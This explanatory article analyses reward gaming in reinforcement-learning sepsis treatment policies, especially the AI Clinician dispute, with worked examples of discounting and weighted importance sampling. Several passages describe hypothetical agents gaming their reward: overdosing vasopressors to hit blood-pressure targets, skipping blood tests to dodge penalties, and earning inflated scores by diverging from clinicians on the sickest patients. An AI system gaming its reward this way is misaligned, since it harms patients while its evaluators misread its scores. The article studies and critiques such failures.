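# Reward gaming in treatment policies learned from intensive-care records

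## How treatment policies are learned from intensive-care records

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions from a numerical score, the reward. Since the 2010s, researchers have applied it to records from intensive-care units, where staff log patients' measurements and treatments around the clock. They hope to find doses and timings that save more lives than current practice does. Liu, See and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, found 21 such studies from 2010 to 2019, 16 of them on drug dosing. The most cited system, the AI Clinician (Komorowski and colleagues, 2018), recommends doses for patients with sepsis.

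A program that learns a treatment policy from intensive-care records will use any pattern in them that raises the score its designers chose. It can therefore score highly with a rule that helps nobody. Critics have alleged this of several medical systems, though the failures they describe are quite different from one another.

### Sepsis and the disputed dose

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by an infection. The international guideline *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (2026) reports about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. In severe cases, the blood vessels widen and leak, blood pressure drops, and the organs get too little blood. To raise blood pressure, clinicians mainly give fluid through a vein, which refills the circulation, or a vasopressor, a drug that narrows the vessels. Excess fluid collects in the tissues and can damage organs, as can too much vasopressor.

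Nobody knows the right balance of fluid and vasopressors with much confidence. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) recommend starting with at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, or 2.4 litres for an 80-kilogram person, but the panel rates the evidence for this as low in certainty. It suggests adding vasopressors if blood pressure stays low, based on evidence of very low certainty. For patients who still have poor circulation after the first 30 millilitres per kilogram, the panel accepts either generous or restrictive use of fluid, depending on the patient and the hospital.

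Trials have not settled how much fluid to give patients in septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, or when to start vasopressors. *ARISE FLUIDS* (2026) compared less fluid and early vasopressors with more fluid and later vasopressors. It found no difference in the number of days patients spent alive and out of hospital up to day 90, according to *Landmark Australasian study finds no survival benefit from earlier vasopressors*, a summary by the New Zealand research institute MRINZ. Survival was also similar, although fluid on the lungs was rarer with early vasopressors (0.6% against 5.0%). An average over all patients does not show whether some do better on one strategy and some on the other, which the learning programs are supposed to find out. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that only 9% of treatment recommendations in intensive care rest on randomised trials.

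### One patient's stay as a chain of decisions

Before a program can learn a treatment policy, researchers divide each patient's stay into time steps. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) used four-hour steps for 19,275 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. Each step has a *state*, which summarizes the patient's condition, and an *action*, which is the treatment given. They drew the state from 47 measurements and personal details. They sorted fluid doses into five levels (none, then four levels of increasing dose) and did the same for vasopressor doses, which makes 25 possible actions.

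An invented patient's record covers three windows. She arrives with pneumonia and a mean blood pressure of 52, and the team gives her a lot of fluid and no vasopressor. Four hours later her pressure is 58, so the team cuts the fluid and starts a moderate dose of vasopressor. In the third window her pressure holds at 67, the team tapers the drug, and she leaves the unit alive.

The *reward* is the number attached to each step. In Gottesman and colleagues' scheme, the patient earns 0 in the first two windows and, because she survives, a positive reward, say +100, in the last. If she had died, the last reward would have been −100. Researchers call this reward *sparse* because it arrives only at the end of the record. A *dense* reward arrives in every window, for instance a few points when blood pressure rises or when the SOFA score (a bedside measure that sums the failure of six organ systems)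 falls. A dense reward is *mechanism-anchored* if it is built on quantities through which the treatment is thought to act on the body, such as blood pressure for a vasopressor.

The *discount factor* is a number slightly below one that shrinks a reward for every step of delay, and its value shapes the program's objective. At 0.99, her +100 is worth 99 as seen from the second window and about 98 from the first, so timing hardly matters. At 0.95, the reward for survival would shrink to roughly half over 13 windows, the average stay in the data of Gottesman and colleagues. A quick recovery then scores well above a slow one, and a late death is penalised less than an early one.

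A *policy* is a rule that gives a treatment for each state. Many of these programs find a good policy by learning *Q-values*. The Q-value of a treatment in a state is the expected total discounted reward from giving that treatment now and following the policy afterwards. Suppose that in our patient's second state the Q-value is 40 for a moderate vasopressor dose with little fluid, and 20 for more fluid alone. Ignoring the discount, 40 corresponds to 70% survival (0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100) and 20 to 60%. The policy gives the vasopressor with little fluid because that option has the higher Q-value.

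The program calculates these values backwards, from the end of the stay to admission. The value of an action in the last window comes directly from the +100 or −100. The value of an earlier action comes from the best-rated action in the state that follows. An overrated action late in the stay therefore inflates the ratings of the earlier actions that lead to it.

### Learning without being able to act

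When an agent (the learning program) overrates a move in a game, it can try the move, lose, and lower the move's Q-value. Nobody can let a half-trained agent experiment on patients in this way, so it has to learn *offline*, from a fixed set of past records. Those records show results only for the treatments that clinicians chose to give. The clinicians' pattern of treatment is called the *behaviour policy*. If they never withheld vasopressors from a patient in deep shock, the records contain no outcome for that choice. The agent will still assign the choice a Q-value, but it will have no data to correct that value if it is wrong.

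The records are also subject to *confounding by indication*. Sicker patients receive more treatment and also die more often, so treatment can look harmful even where it helps. Fluids for sepsis may be an example. The protocol of the ARISE FLUIDS trial (Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation) cites observational studies that linked larger volumes of fluid to higher mortality. It also cites CLASSIC, a large randomised trial in which restricting fluid did not reduce mortality at 90 days. Randomisation breaks the link between how ill patients are and how much fluid they get, which would explain why the apparent harm was not seen in CLASSIC. This doesn't prove that confounding was the cause, because the estimates from the trials are still too imprecise to exclude a real effect in either direction.

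An analyst can correct for severity only if someone recorded it and the state retains it. Compressing a patient's measurements into a state loses a lot of information. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients' measurements into 100 clusters, used the cluster as the state and learned a policy. When they repeated the clustering with the same data and algorithm but different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the first on only about 26% of treatment choices.

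*Off-policy evaluation* uses old records to estimate how well a finished policy would have done. The most common family of methods gives more weight to past patients whose treatment happened to match the new policy, then averages their outcomes. The treatment has to match in every time window, so most patients get no weight. In one test set of 3,855 patients, Gottesman and colleagues found that on average only 25 had any weight under the learned policy, and their stays were short, at 3.7 windows compared with the usual 13.

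### Four ways to an undeserved score

*Reward gaming* means obtaining a high measured reward in a way that does not serve the reward's intended purpose. Agents that learn from medical records can do this in at least four ways, which researchers often conflate.

The simplest form of reward gaming occurs when the reward measures the wrong thing. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) warn in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* that an agent rewarded only for reaching blood-pressure targets may overdose patients on vasopressors, which would bring their blood pressure to the target but harm them later. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, imagine an agent that also decides which blood tests to order. If the agent is penalized when a test shows signs of a worsening infection, it can avoid the penalty by not ordering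 the test.

A policy can also score well because of errors in the Q-values, even when the reward is sound. Some estimates are too high by accident, mostly those based on few patients or none, and a rule that always picks the highest estimate will repeatedly select them. Riachi and colleagues call the error for unseen treatments *extrapolation error*. When Gottesman and colleagues trained an agent on survival alone, it tended to recommend minimal treatment for the patients with the worst SOFA scores. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so aggressive treatment was rated poorly. Minimal treatment was rated higher, although the records contained almost no examples of it for these patients.

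The outcome in that case also reflects how ill the patient already was, which can mislead the program even without the first problem. Riachi and colleagues describe a system for ordering blood tests whose reward included a penalty for rising SOFA scores. A blood test does not change the SOFA score. But clinicians test very ill patients often, and those patients' scores stay high, so the reward penalises frequent testing of the patients who need it. More data of the same kind would only increase the program's confidence in the wrong answer.

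Finally, a flawed evaluation can give a bad policy a high score. Gottesman and colleagues scored several policies with a weighted matching method, and a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors scored best. To score that policy, the method could keep only patients who had received neither treatment, and those patients had not been very ill to begin with. The team also tried a cruder check, plotting death rates against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose a policy recommended. The learned policy, random doses and the policy of never treating all produced the same U-shaped curve. Deaths were lowest where the gap was zero, which could be mistaken for strong evidence that a policy works.

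Many researchers would use the term reward gaming, or more usually *reward hacking*, only when the reward itself is misdirected. They class wrong Q-values as estimation error, the effect of illness on outcomes as confounding, and skewed evaluations as bias. Riachi and colleagues divide their survey roughly this way, and the 2019 guidelines of Gottesman and colleagues also treat missing variables, thin data and faulty rewards as separate questions. The distinction is useful because only some of these failures would earn the agent a high reward in practice. An agent that overdoses patients to hit a blood pressure target would collect its points on a ward. An agent that withholds treatment from the sickest patients would receive −100 for each death if the treatment had been keeping them alive, because the reward was right but the agent's estimate of it was wrong. The remedies also differ, since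 changing the reward cannot correct the estimated value of a treatment that no clinician ever tried.

There is also a case for the broad usage. No policy collects reward offline, so researchers have only an estimated score when they announce that a policy outperforms clinicians. Selecting a policy for that score favors errors in the estimate as well as the policy's merits.

### The claim for dense rewards

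In *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) use the term broadly. They write that any agent that learns from a sparse end-state reward will exploit "whatever shortcuts the data permit", including those that come from *data artefacts*, which are patterns produced by how care was recorded, selected or processed rather than by what treatment does. They call dense, mechanism-anchored rewards "the principal defense".

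The paper proposes a reinforcement-learning scheme for chronic-disease care, and its authors work for Altitude, a company in that field. The claim appears in a paragraph of the literature review, which uses the AI Clinician as an example but offers no experiment to support it. The paper attributes the point about sparse rewards to the 2019 guidelines, but they contain no such statement. The guidelines' own example of a bad reward is the blood-pressure target, which is about as dense and as close to the mechanism of a vasopressor as a reward can be.

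Still, there is a case for giving a reward in every window. With a single reward at the end of 13 windows, it is hard to tell which of the 13 decisions mattered. Gottesman and colleagues name this sparsity as one of two reasons why off-policy evaluation is unreliable in sepsis, and they contrast it with glucose control in diabetes, where each step could carry its own reward. A reward in every window should make both the Q-values and the evaluation less noisy. It seems much less likely to undo confounding, since the penalty on SOFA scores in the blood-test system was itself a dense reward. Each quantity added to a reward also creates another chance of rewarding the wrong thing. Riachi and colleagues judge rewards for survival alone to be "simpler and less prone to misspecification" than rewards built on the SOFA score, which is close to the opposite of what Singh and colleagues recommend.

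Singh and colleagues compared two agents on simulated patients with high blood pressure or type 2 diabetes. One agent received rewards at three milestones: a first meaningful improvement, a larger one, and sustained control of the disease. The other received its reward at the end of the record, based on whether the disease was under control by then. Both also received small penalties for treatment changes and outreach, and the rest of their training was the same. In diabetes, the agent rewarded at the end brought 42% of patients under sustained control, compared with 17% for the milestone agent and 27% for the simulated clinicians. For high blood pressure, the figures were 18%, 12% and 14%, respectively.

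The researchers suggest that the milestones, a dense reward, seem to over-reward partial responses and leave too little incentive to go on to full control. The test slightly favoured the end reward, which was based on nearly the same result that the researchers then measured. Sepsis researchers with only a survival flag can also match the reward to the measured outcome, but that match is little evidence of how the reward would perform on noisy hospital data. The simulation was also coarse, and the researchers did not test whether either reward protects an agent from artefacts in real records.

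## The AI Clinician for sepsis

Researchers at Imperial College London and several American partners introduced the AI Clinician, which Singh and colleagues use as their example, in 2018. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues reported that its treatments had a higher estimated value, on average, than those of human clinicians. They also found that patients died least often when their doctors happened to give the doses it would have recommended. Both results come from old records, and nobody had treated a patient on the program's advice.

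### From records to a policy

The team trained the program on 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III and tested it on 79,073 admissions from the eICU Research Institute Database (eRI), a Philips collection from hospitals across the United States. All the patients were adults with a suspected infection and a SOFA score of at least 2. The team excluded 331 of the 459 intensive-care units in eRI because their records of fluids or vasopressors were too sparse. MIMIC-III records ran from up to 24 hours before the estimated onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it, and eRI records covered the first 72 hours after admission. Each patient's record was divided into at most 18 four-hour windows, which other researchers have criticised as too coarse.

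The team also removed patients whose doctors had given up on treatment as futile. Otherwise, stopping vasopressors shortly before death would have looked like an attempt to save the patient. The team identified these patients as those who had received vasopressors, were off them at the end of the record, and died within 24 hours. This rule may create another artefact, because it removes patients who died soon after coming off vasopressors, even if their doctors were still trying to save them, but keeps those who survived. Stopping the drug late in the record could therefore look safer than it was.

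The team clustered the windows into 750 states using 48 variables, including vital signs, blood tests and earlier illnesses, then added two end states for death and discharge. There were 25 treatments, as in Gottesman and colleagues' scheme. The top levels were more than 530 millilitres of fluid in four hours and more than 0.45 micrograms of vasopressor per kilogram per minute, measured as the equivalent dose of norepinephrine, the standard drug.

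The program relies on a *transition table*, which the team built by counting how often a treatment in a given state led to each of the other states. The table covers 18,750 combinations of state and treatment, and the training set (a random 80% of MIMIC-III) had 13,666 patients. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), a reply to a critique by Jeter and colleagues, gives the average length of a record as 14.42 windows. That makes roughly 197,000 windows, or an average of between 10 and 11 per combination, with far fewer for unusual treatments.

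To keep the program away from treatments with almost no data, the team excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times, which is a low threshold. *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) rebuilt the model as a public test bed for learning algorithms and raised the threshold to 20 to get more accurate probabilities. In their defence, Komorowski and colleagues note that clinicians had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. But in the other 237, clinicians had chosen it 5% of the time or less. An average state holds about 260 windows, so the recommendation for a treatment chosen that rarely would rest on about 13 examples at most.

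With the table in hand, the value of a treatment *a* in a state *s* is

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′, s, a) × [R(s′) + 0.99 × V(s′)]

where the sum runs over every possible next state s′. T is the share of past cases that moved to s′, R is the reward on arrival (+100 for survival, −100 for death, 0 for anything else), and V is the value of s′ under the current policy. Suppose clinicians gave some dose 50 times in a state. Ten patients reached the end of their record and survived, one died, and 39 moved to a state worth 60. The dose is then worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.02 × 100 + 0.78 × 0.99 × 60, or about 64.

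The team used *policy iteration* to find the best policy. The method starts with a random policy, calculates the value of every state, switches each state to its highest-valued treatment, and repeats the last two steps until the policy stops changing. The resulting policy is optimal for the table, but it may not be optimal for patients if the table is wrong.

The team repeated this process 500 times, each with a different random 80% of the MIMIC-III data and a fresh clustering. They scored each policy on the remaining 20% with weighted importance sampling (WIS), a weighted matching method like the one Gottesman and colleagues used. They assumed that the policy follows its own recommendation 99% of the time and picks another treatment 1% of the time, so that a single mismatch would not reduce a patient's weight to zero. If that 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 treatments, a single mismatch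 still cuts the weight by a factor of about 2,400, other things being equal.

Of the 500 policies, the team kept the one whose 95% confidence interval had the highest lower bound. The paper presents this as the choice that maximises statistical safety. A confidence bound protects against noise when there is one candidate, but the best of 500 is also likely to have had a lucky clustering and a lucky split of the data. The eRI test is a reasonable guard against this, because the team did not use eRI to pick the winner. Support was weaker in another check, in which the team held the AI policy fixed and estimated the clinicians' policy in 500 different ways. The AI's lower bound exceeded the clinicians' upper bound only 66.4% of the time.

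### The reported results

On the eRI patients, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the clinicians' policy, on a scale from −100 to +100. The interquartile ranges (the middle half of the resampled estimates) were 84.3 to 87.7 for the AI policy and 54.7 to 58.8 for the clinicians'. The paper also plots scores for random treatment and a policy of giving no drugs across the 500 models, but gives no figures for them in the text. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues concede that the estimate for the no-drug policy draws on only the healthiest patients. Jeter and colleagues had argued that this bias explains the AI policy's score, but Komorowski and colleagues deny this because the AI policy gives more vasopressors than clinicians do.

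On average, the program recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the patients had received. The eRI patients received vasopressors 17% of the time. Under the AI policy they would have received them 30% of the time, with most of the extra treatment at low doses. When the actual vasopressor dose differed from the recommended one, it was lower 75% of the time. Among patients who received less than recommended, the median shortfall was 0.13 micrograms per kilogram per minute.

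Clinicians gave a vasopressor dose very close to the recommended one 58% of the time, but most of this agreement was on giving none. Clinicians gave no vasopressor in 83% of windows and the program recommended none in 70%, so these must have coincided in at least 53% of windows. At most five of the 58 percentage points can therefore be agreement on an actual dose. For fluids, agreement was about 36%.

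The paper's other main result is a plot of mortality against the average gap between the dose each patient received and the dose the program recommended. Mortality was lowest near zero and rose as patients received more or less than the recommended dose. The paper presents this as further validation. Higher mortality among patients whose doses matched the recommendations would have been a clear warning of a bad policy, but the plot cannot show that matching the recommendations saved anyone. Many of the patients whose vasopressor doses matched needed none and got none, and such patients tend to survive whatever the program recommends. Gottesman and colleagues found that random doses and a policy of never treating passed the same test.

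Averaging the gap over a whole stay also lets opposite errors cancel out, as Komorowski and colleagues admit. A patient who gets a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little counts as a perfect match. When the researchers replotted the data using the total absolute difference, which prevents this, they got what they call "a different picture".

The authors also tested the transition table. They simulated 2.5 million stays under the clinicians' own policy and got a mortality of 22.47% and an average length of 14.51 windows, against 22.5% and 14.42 in the records. (The 2018 paper gives 90-day mortality in MIMIC-III as 18.9%, and the reply does not explain the difference.) These results should be close, because the team built the table by counting transitions in the same kind of records. The simulation did not test whether the table is right about treatments that clinicians chose less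 often, which the AI policy depends on.

The rebuilt model in *ICU-Sepsis* gives some reason to worry. In it, 78% of simulated patients survive under the clinicians' estimated policy, the same share as when treatments are picked at random. Under the best policy, 88% survive. Choudhary and colleagues explain the tie by their removal of rare treatments, which leaves only reasonable care to choose from. That is plausible, but if all the remaining choices are reasonable, it is a bit strange that the best policy saves another ten patients in every hundred. Some of the gain may be noise, since the same estimated table is used to pick the best treatments and to score them. *ICU-Sepsis* warns against drawing medical conclusions from the model.

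### What the survival reward favours

Komorowski and colleagues chose 90-day survival as the reward because, they say, it is what matters to patients. Critics would have preferred shorter-term goals such as blood pressure. But even when only survival is rewarded, the discount factor and the definition of a record's end make some timings preferable to others.

The model assumes that an episode ends in death or discharge, but in the data it often ends because the recording period runs out. The median MIMIC-III patient spent 3.1 days in intensive care, slightly longer than the 72 hours that a record could cover. If a patient is alive when the record stops but dies on day 60, the episode still receives a reward of −100, assigned to the last recorded window. Episode length is therefore a poor guide to how long the patient lived. *medR* (2026), which proposes a different reward, warns that penalising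 deaths after discharge may also teach an agent that discharge itself is bad.

The AI Clinician used a discount factor of 0.99 so that late deaths would count nearly as much as early ones. The +100 for survival is worth about 96 after four steps and about 87 after 14. With a probability of survival *p* and *n* steps to the end, the expected value is 100 × (2p − 1) × 0.99ⁿ. This value is positive when survival is more likely than death, so an agent gains by ending the episode sooner. When death is more likely, the value is negative and the agent gains by delaying the end.

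Other teams use different versions of the reward. Nanayakkara (2022) notes that some sepsis studies reward release and penalise death, while others only penalise death. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, give +100 for survival and nothing for death, citing a workshop paper on sparse rewards by Shi, Lafrance and Tang. Without discounting, these variants are interchangeable because each one ranks policies by the share of patients who survive. With a discount of 0.99, they can rank policies differently. The table compares a treatment that ends the episode after four steps with 80% survival to one that ends it after 14 steps.

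| Reward at the end | Value of 80% survival after 4 steps | Survival after 14 steps that has the same value |
|---|---|---|
| +100 for survival, 0 for death | 76.8 | 88.5% |
| +100 for survival, −100 for death | 57.6 | 83.2% |
| 0 for survival, −100 for death | −19.2 | 77.9% |

An agent rewarded only for survival would choose a quick treatment that saves 80 of 100 patients over a slow one that saves 88. An agent penalised only for deaths has the opposite bias, and would accept 78 survivors instead of 80 if the deaths came ten steps later. The AI Clinician's symmetrical reward falls between the two, and can lose about three lives in a hundred at this level of survival. No doctor would want these choices, but they result from the reward and the discount, not from misreading the data.

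The practical importance of this effect is less clear. Choudhary and colleagues set the discount factor to 1 in order "to prioritize patient survival over treatment speed". Episodes average 11.0 steps under their best policy and 9.2 under the clinicians' policy, so discounting would put their policy at a disadvantage. But its lead in survival is so large that it would still rank well ahead with a discount factor of 0.99. The effect should mainly appear where two treatments have similar survival and one of them tends to be given shortly before the end of a record.

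Length is also a poor guide to treatment in those cases. In Sun and Tang's data, survivors spent an average of 45.7 hours in intensive care and non-survivors spent 61.4. Short stays partly reflect milder illness, so a policy that prefers treatments soon followed by the end of a stay can end up preferring whatever doctors give to less sick patients. How strongly it does so also depends on the window size. Sun and Tang trained with a discount of 0.99 while varying the window from one hour to eight. Over an 80-hour record, a reward of +100 shrinks to about 45 with one-hour windows and about 90 with eight-hour windows.

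They evaluated their policies without a discount, so the scores are easy to read. Their clinicians score 94.09 because about 94% of the patients survived. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) still uses a discount factor of 0.99 and describes the terminal mortality reward as a widely used baseline.

The AI Clinician's scores are discounted, so they depend on the length of patients' records as well as on survival. The clinicians' score of 56.9 is close to what the eRI patients' mortality implies. Of these patients, 16.4% died in hospital, which gives a score of 67 without a discount and about 58 after 14 steps. The AI policy's score of 84.5 is much harder to believe. Certain survival scores only about 87 after 14 steps, so 84.5 implies a mortality of between 1 and 2%, unless the patients who counted in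 the estimate had unusually short records.

The quartiles look odd as well. The lower one, 84.3, equals the value of certain survival discounted over 17 steps, the delay in a full record of 18 windows. The upper one, 87.7, is within 0.1 of the value after 13 steps. As a robustness check, the team also shifted slow laboratory results four hours later, since doctors would not have seen them at once. This check gave a median of 85.1 and quartiles of 85.1 and 86.0, which match certain survival after 16 and 15 steps. These matches could be a coincidence, but they are what one would expect if, in most of the resampled data sets, a handful of surviving patients carried nearly all of the weight.

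## Whether the AI Clinician's score came from avoiding the sickest patients

A policy can score well under weighted importance sampling (WIS) because the patients whose treatment matched it were likely to live anyway. This may have happened with the AI policy's score of 84.5 if a few survivors carried most of the weight. In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) argued that the AI Clinician's score leaves out the sickest patients. The AI Clinician's developers rejected this the same year. Both sides accept that the score for a policy of giving no drugs at all leaves those patients out. The same is plausible for the AI policy, but neither side ran the test that would settle the question.

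### How WIS weighs each patient

WIS gives patient *i* a weight, which multiplies a ratio of two probabilities over every window of the stay. The policy's estimated value is then the weighted average of the patients' rewards:

wᵢ = ∏ₜ [ πₑ(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ) ]

V = Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here πₑ(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the new policy would give the treatment the patient received in window *t*, and π_b(aₜ | sₜ) is the estimated probability that clinicians would give it. Rᵢ is the patient's discounted reward. If clinicians gave a treatment to a quarter of the patients in some state and the new policy would give it to all of them, each patient who received it counts four times, to stand in for three similar patients who got something else. If the new policy would never give a treatment the patient received, the weight for the whole stay is zero. The weight does not depend on the patient's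 outcome.

The effective sample size shows how many patients the average really rests on:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size equals the number of patients when all the weights are equal, and falls towards 1 as one patient's weight comes to dominate. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of stroke treatment, credits the formula to the statistician Leslie Kish and cites a common rule of thumb that the effective sample size should be at least 10% of the number of patients.

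In an invented example, clinicians decide once, for each of 100 patients, whether to treat. Sixty of the patients are mildly ill. The clinicians leave 50 of these untreated, and 48 live. They treat the other 10, and nine live. The remaining 40 patients are severely ill. The clinicians leave four of these untreated, and one lives. They treat the other 36, and 22 live. In all, 80 of the 100 patients survive.

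If the state leaves out severity, all 54 untreated patients look alike and get the same weight. A policy of never treating anyone then scores 49/54, or about 91%, well above the clinicians' score. Only four of those 54 patients (7%) were severely ill, compared with 40% of the whole group.

If the state includes severity, an untreated mild patient gets a weight of 60/50, or 1.2, and an untreated severe patient gets 40/4, or 10. The score is then (48 × 1.2 + 1 × 10) / 100, about 68%. The correction works, but it puts 40% of the total weight on the four untreated severe patients. If one more of them had lived, the score would have been 78%.

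| Policy | Score without severity in the state | Score with severity in the state | Effective sample size with severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never treat | 91% | 68% | 21 |
| Treat everyone | 67% | 78% | 25 |
| Treat only the severely ill | not possible | 82% | 86 |

The wrong score for never treating has an effective sample size of 54 and the correct score has 21, so a reader who checked only the effective sample size would trust the wrong score more. Although 21 out of 100 is well above the 10% rule of thumb, one patient can move the result by ten points.

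Recording severity does not help if clinicians treated every severe patient. Suppose they had treated all 40 severe patients and 24 had lived. No severe patient would match the never-treat policy, so WIS would score it only on the 50 untreated mild patients, 48 of whom lived, for a score of 96%. A policy that gives mild patients no treatment and severe patients double the usual dose would also score 96%, because nobody received a double dose. That policy would use far more of the drug than clinicians did, and the records contain no evidence on whether the double dose would help or kill patients.

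The weights should average about one, so 100 patients should have a total weight of about 100. Here the total is 60 because the severe patients have dropped out of the calculation, which is a warning sign. Dividing by 100 instead of 60 would lower the score to 58%, as if all the missing patients had died. This method is ordinary, unweighted importance sampling, and it is unusable on real sepsis records. When Gottesman and colleagues tried it, the estimates varied by many orders of magnitude more than the possible range of −100 to +100, so they moved to weighted methods and accepted the bias.

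### The critique

Jeter and colleagues started from the developers' own plot of the scores of 500 models. In most of the models, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the clinicians' policy. They write that this "does not pass the smell test", and they are surely right, since few people believe that patients in septic shock do better with no fluids and no vasopressors. They also note that nearly two-thirds of the patients never received a vasopressor, which gives a zero-drug policy many survivors whose treatment it can match.

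They then rebuilt the system from the paper's description, because they had asked for the code in October 2018 and only received a link in February 2019, days before they published. They used 5,366 patients from MIMIC-III who had all received both fluids and vasopressors, because they wanted patients who had clearly needed treatment. This group was much sicker than the original, with a mortality of 40%. They also used one-hour windows instead of four-hour ones.

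The rebuilt system showed the same pattern of scores. The clinicians' policy scored roughly 15 to 20 and the best AI policy scored 40, which the critics translate into a mortality of about 30%. But the critics also plotted the agent's recommendations for one patient against that patient's blood pressure. For much of the time between hours 20 and 35, the agent recommended neither fluid nor vasopressor even though the patient's mean pressure was below the recommended target of 65.

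Jeter and colleagues blame both the way the system represents patients and the way WIS scores policies. When a patient dies despite the best possible care, the death counts in full against the clinicians' policy, but it drops out of the AI policy's score if the AI would have acted differently. They conclude that an agent can learn to avoid dosing very sick patients, or can "game the system" by acting differently from clinicians in difficult cases.

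They write that they "believe" this is the answer, which is fair wording because they did not test it. They could have compared the severity of the patients who carried the weight with that of the rest, or scored the AI policy separately for mild and severe patients. They could also have counted how often the policy ignored low blood pressure across the whole group, instead of showing one patient.

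Singh and colleagues write that Jeter and colleagues "demonstrated" an artefact. Jeter and colleagues showed that weighted importance sampling (WIS) ranked an absurd policy above the clinicians, and that their own agent recommended no treatment for one patient with low blood pressure. They did not show that the AI Clinician's score came from avoiding sick patients. They also did not show that its survival reward was to blame, which an argument for dense rewards would need to establish.

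*Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021), a later sepsis paper, makes the same argument about scoring without applying it to any particular system. It describes a hypothetical agent that always withholds treatment from critically ill patients. Clinicians rarely do this, so the weights of treated patients who died would shrink towards zero, removing most of the negative rewards and giving the agent a misleadingly high value. The team therefore left statistical evaluation out of its study, but this paper also gives no experimental evidence for the argument.

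### The developers' reply

Komorowski and colleagues accept that the zero-drug policy's score cannot be compared with the others. They deny that the AI policy's score is biased in the same way, because that policy gives more vasopressor than clinicians do. They argue that if a bias towards healthy, untreated patients had been prominent, the program would mostly have recommended no fluid and no vasopressor. They add that the clinicians' policy is closer to the zero-drug policy than the AI policy is, yet has the lowest score of the three.

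In their view, the rebuild shows nothing about the original, because the critics used a different model and a small, unusual part of the data. Leaving out patients who never received one of the drugs also excluded the decision of whether to start a treatment at all, which is one of the hardest in medicine.

The developers reject the use of the plotted patient as "proof-by-example", since any system will have outliers. They also note that, in the same plot, the human clinicians tolerated a mean pressure of 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in the vasopressor dose. That is very odd care for a patient whom everyone is trying to save, and the developers suspect some outside reason that should perhaps have kept the patient out of the training data.

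These objections to the rebuild are good ones, because one plot from another model cannot show whether, or how often, the AI Clinician neglects low blood pressure. The rebuild also slightly supports the developers' case. Every patient in it had received both drugs, so patients who never needed treatment cannot explain why its AI policy scored higher.

Jeter and colleagues also questioned the external test on eRI, the second database. They noticed that in MIMIC-III, mortality nearly doubled among patients who received up to 1.2 litres less fluid than recommended, while in eRI the same shortfall made no visible difference. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the MIMIC-III test set was far smaller (3,417 patients) and its curve noisier, and that doctors do not know whether restricting fluid is harmful. Both answers are reasonable, but eRI, the larger data set, does not support the idea that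 patients do worse with less fluid than the program recommends. Neither curve can show whether the program's score came from avoiding the sickest patients, because, as Jeter and colleagues acknowledge, sicker patients receive different doses to begin with.

### Training, selection and scoring

Jeter and colleagues mistakenly write that training gave the most weight to actions that matched the clinicians' and led to good outcomes. The AI Clinician team trained each policy on the transition table and used WIS only afterwards, to score the result. The agent never received a WIS score and so could not have learned to raise it, which means the phrase "game the system" is wrong if it describes something the agent learned to do.

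The reply's main defence relies on a similar confusion. A bias towards healthy patients would lead the program to recommend no treatment only if the program had trained on the biased score. It did not, so the bias would affect the score but not the recommendations, and a policy that gives plenty of vasopressor can still get an inflated score.

The double-dose policy in the example above does this. It treats severe patients more aggressively than any clinician did, so no severe patient matches it, and it scores 96%. Disagreeing with clinicians about the patients who die inflates a policy's score, whether the policy treats them more or less aggressively. The developers' evidence that the program prescribes more vasopressor counters the claim that it withholds drugs, but not the claim that its score leaves out the hard cases.

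An average over all patients also doesn't show which patients get the drug. Jeter and colleagues describe an imaginary policy that copies clinicians for patients with few other illnesses and withdraws treatment from patients with many. They use it to criticise the developers' analysis of which variables drove the recommendations, but it would also be a good test case for WIS. A similar policy could add small doses for many mildly ill patients, cut treatment for the sickest and still raise the share of time on vasopressors. Most of the AI Clinician's extra treatment was at low doses, but the reply does not break the doses down by severity, so the sickest patients may have been assigned more treatment than clinicians gave them, less, or about the same.

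The clinicians' low score is also a weak defence. When the policy under evaluation is the clinicians' own, the two probabilities in each ratio are equal, so every patient gets a weight of one and every death counts. Evaluating any other policy drops some patients from the estimate, and they may be mostly those who died. The clinicians' policy can therefore score lowest even though its doses are closer to the zero-drug policy than the AI's are.

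WIS did influence which policy the team published, because they picked the one with the best lower confidence bound out of 500. Suppose that in each test set of 3,417 patients, only about 22 had any real weight. That would be the same share that Gottesman and colleagues found for their own learned policy. If those 22 patients had the typical survival rate of 81%, the chance that all of them lived would be about 1%. Among 500 models, around five would then have a perfect record by luck. (The test sets overlap and the weights are uneven, so this is only a rough guide.)

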